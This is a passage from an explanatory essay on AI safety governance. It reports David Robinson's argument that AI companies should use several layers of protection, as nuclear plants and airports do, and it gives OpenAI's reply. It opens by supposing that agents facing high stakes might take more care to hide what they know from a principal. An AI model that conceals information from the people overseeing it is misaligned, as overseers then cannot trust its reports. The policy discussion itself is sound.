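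Agents might well behave differently if the principal could lose 1,000 points because of a lie. They might be more honest out of concern for her, or more careful to hide what they knew. The arithmetic also depends on her knowing how bad the worst outcome would be, and a board deciding about a new kind of AI model does not know that.

Some critics of the developers therefore base their arguments on other dangerous industries rather than on experiments. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, thinks AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Robinson's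 proposal does not depend on whether testers are honest or executives enjoy control, because extra layers also guard against honest mistakes.
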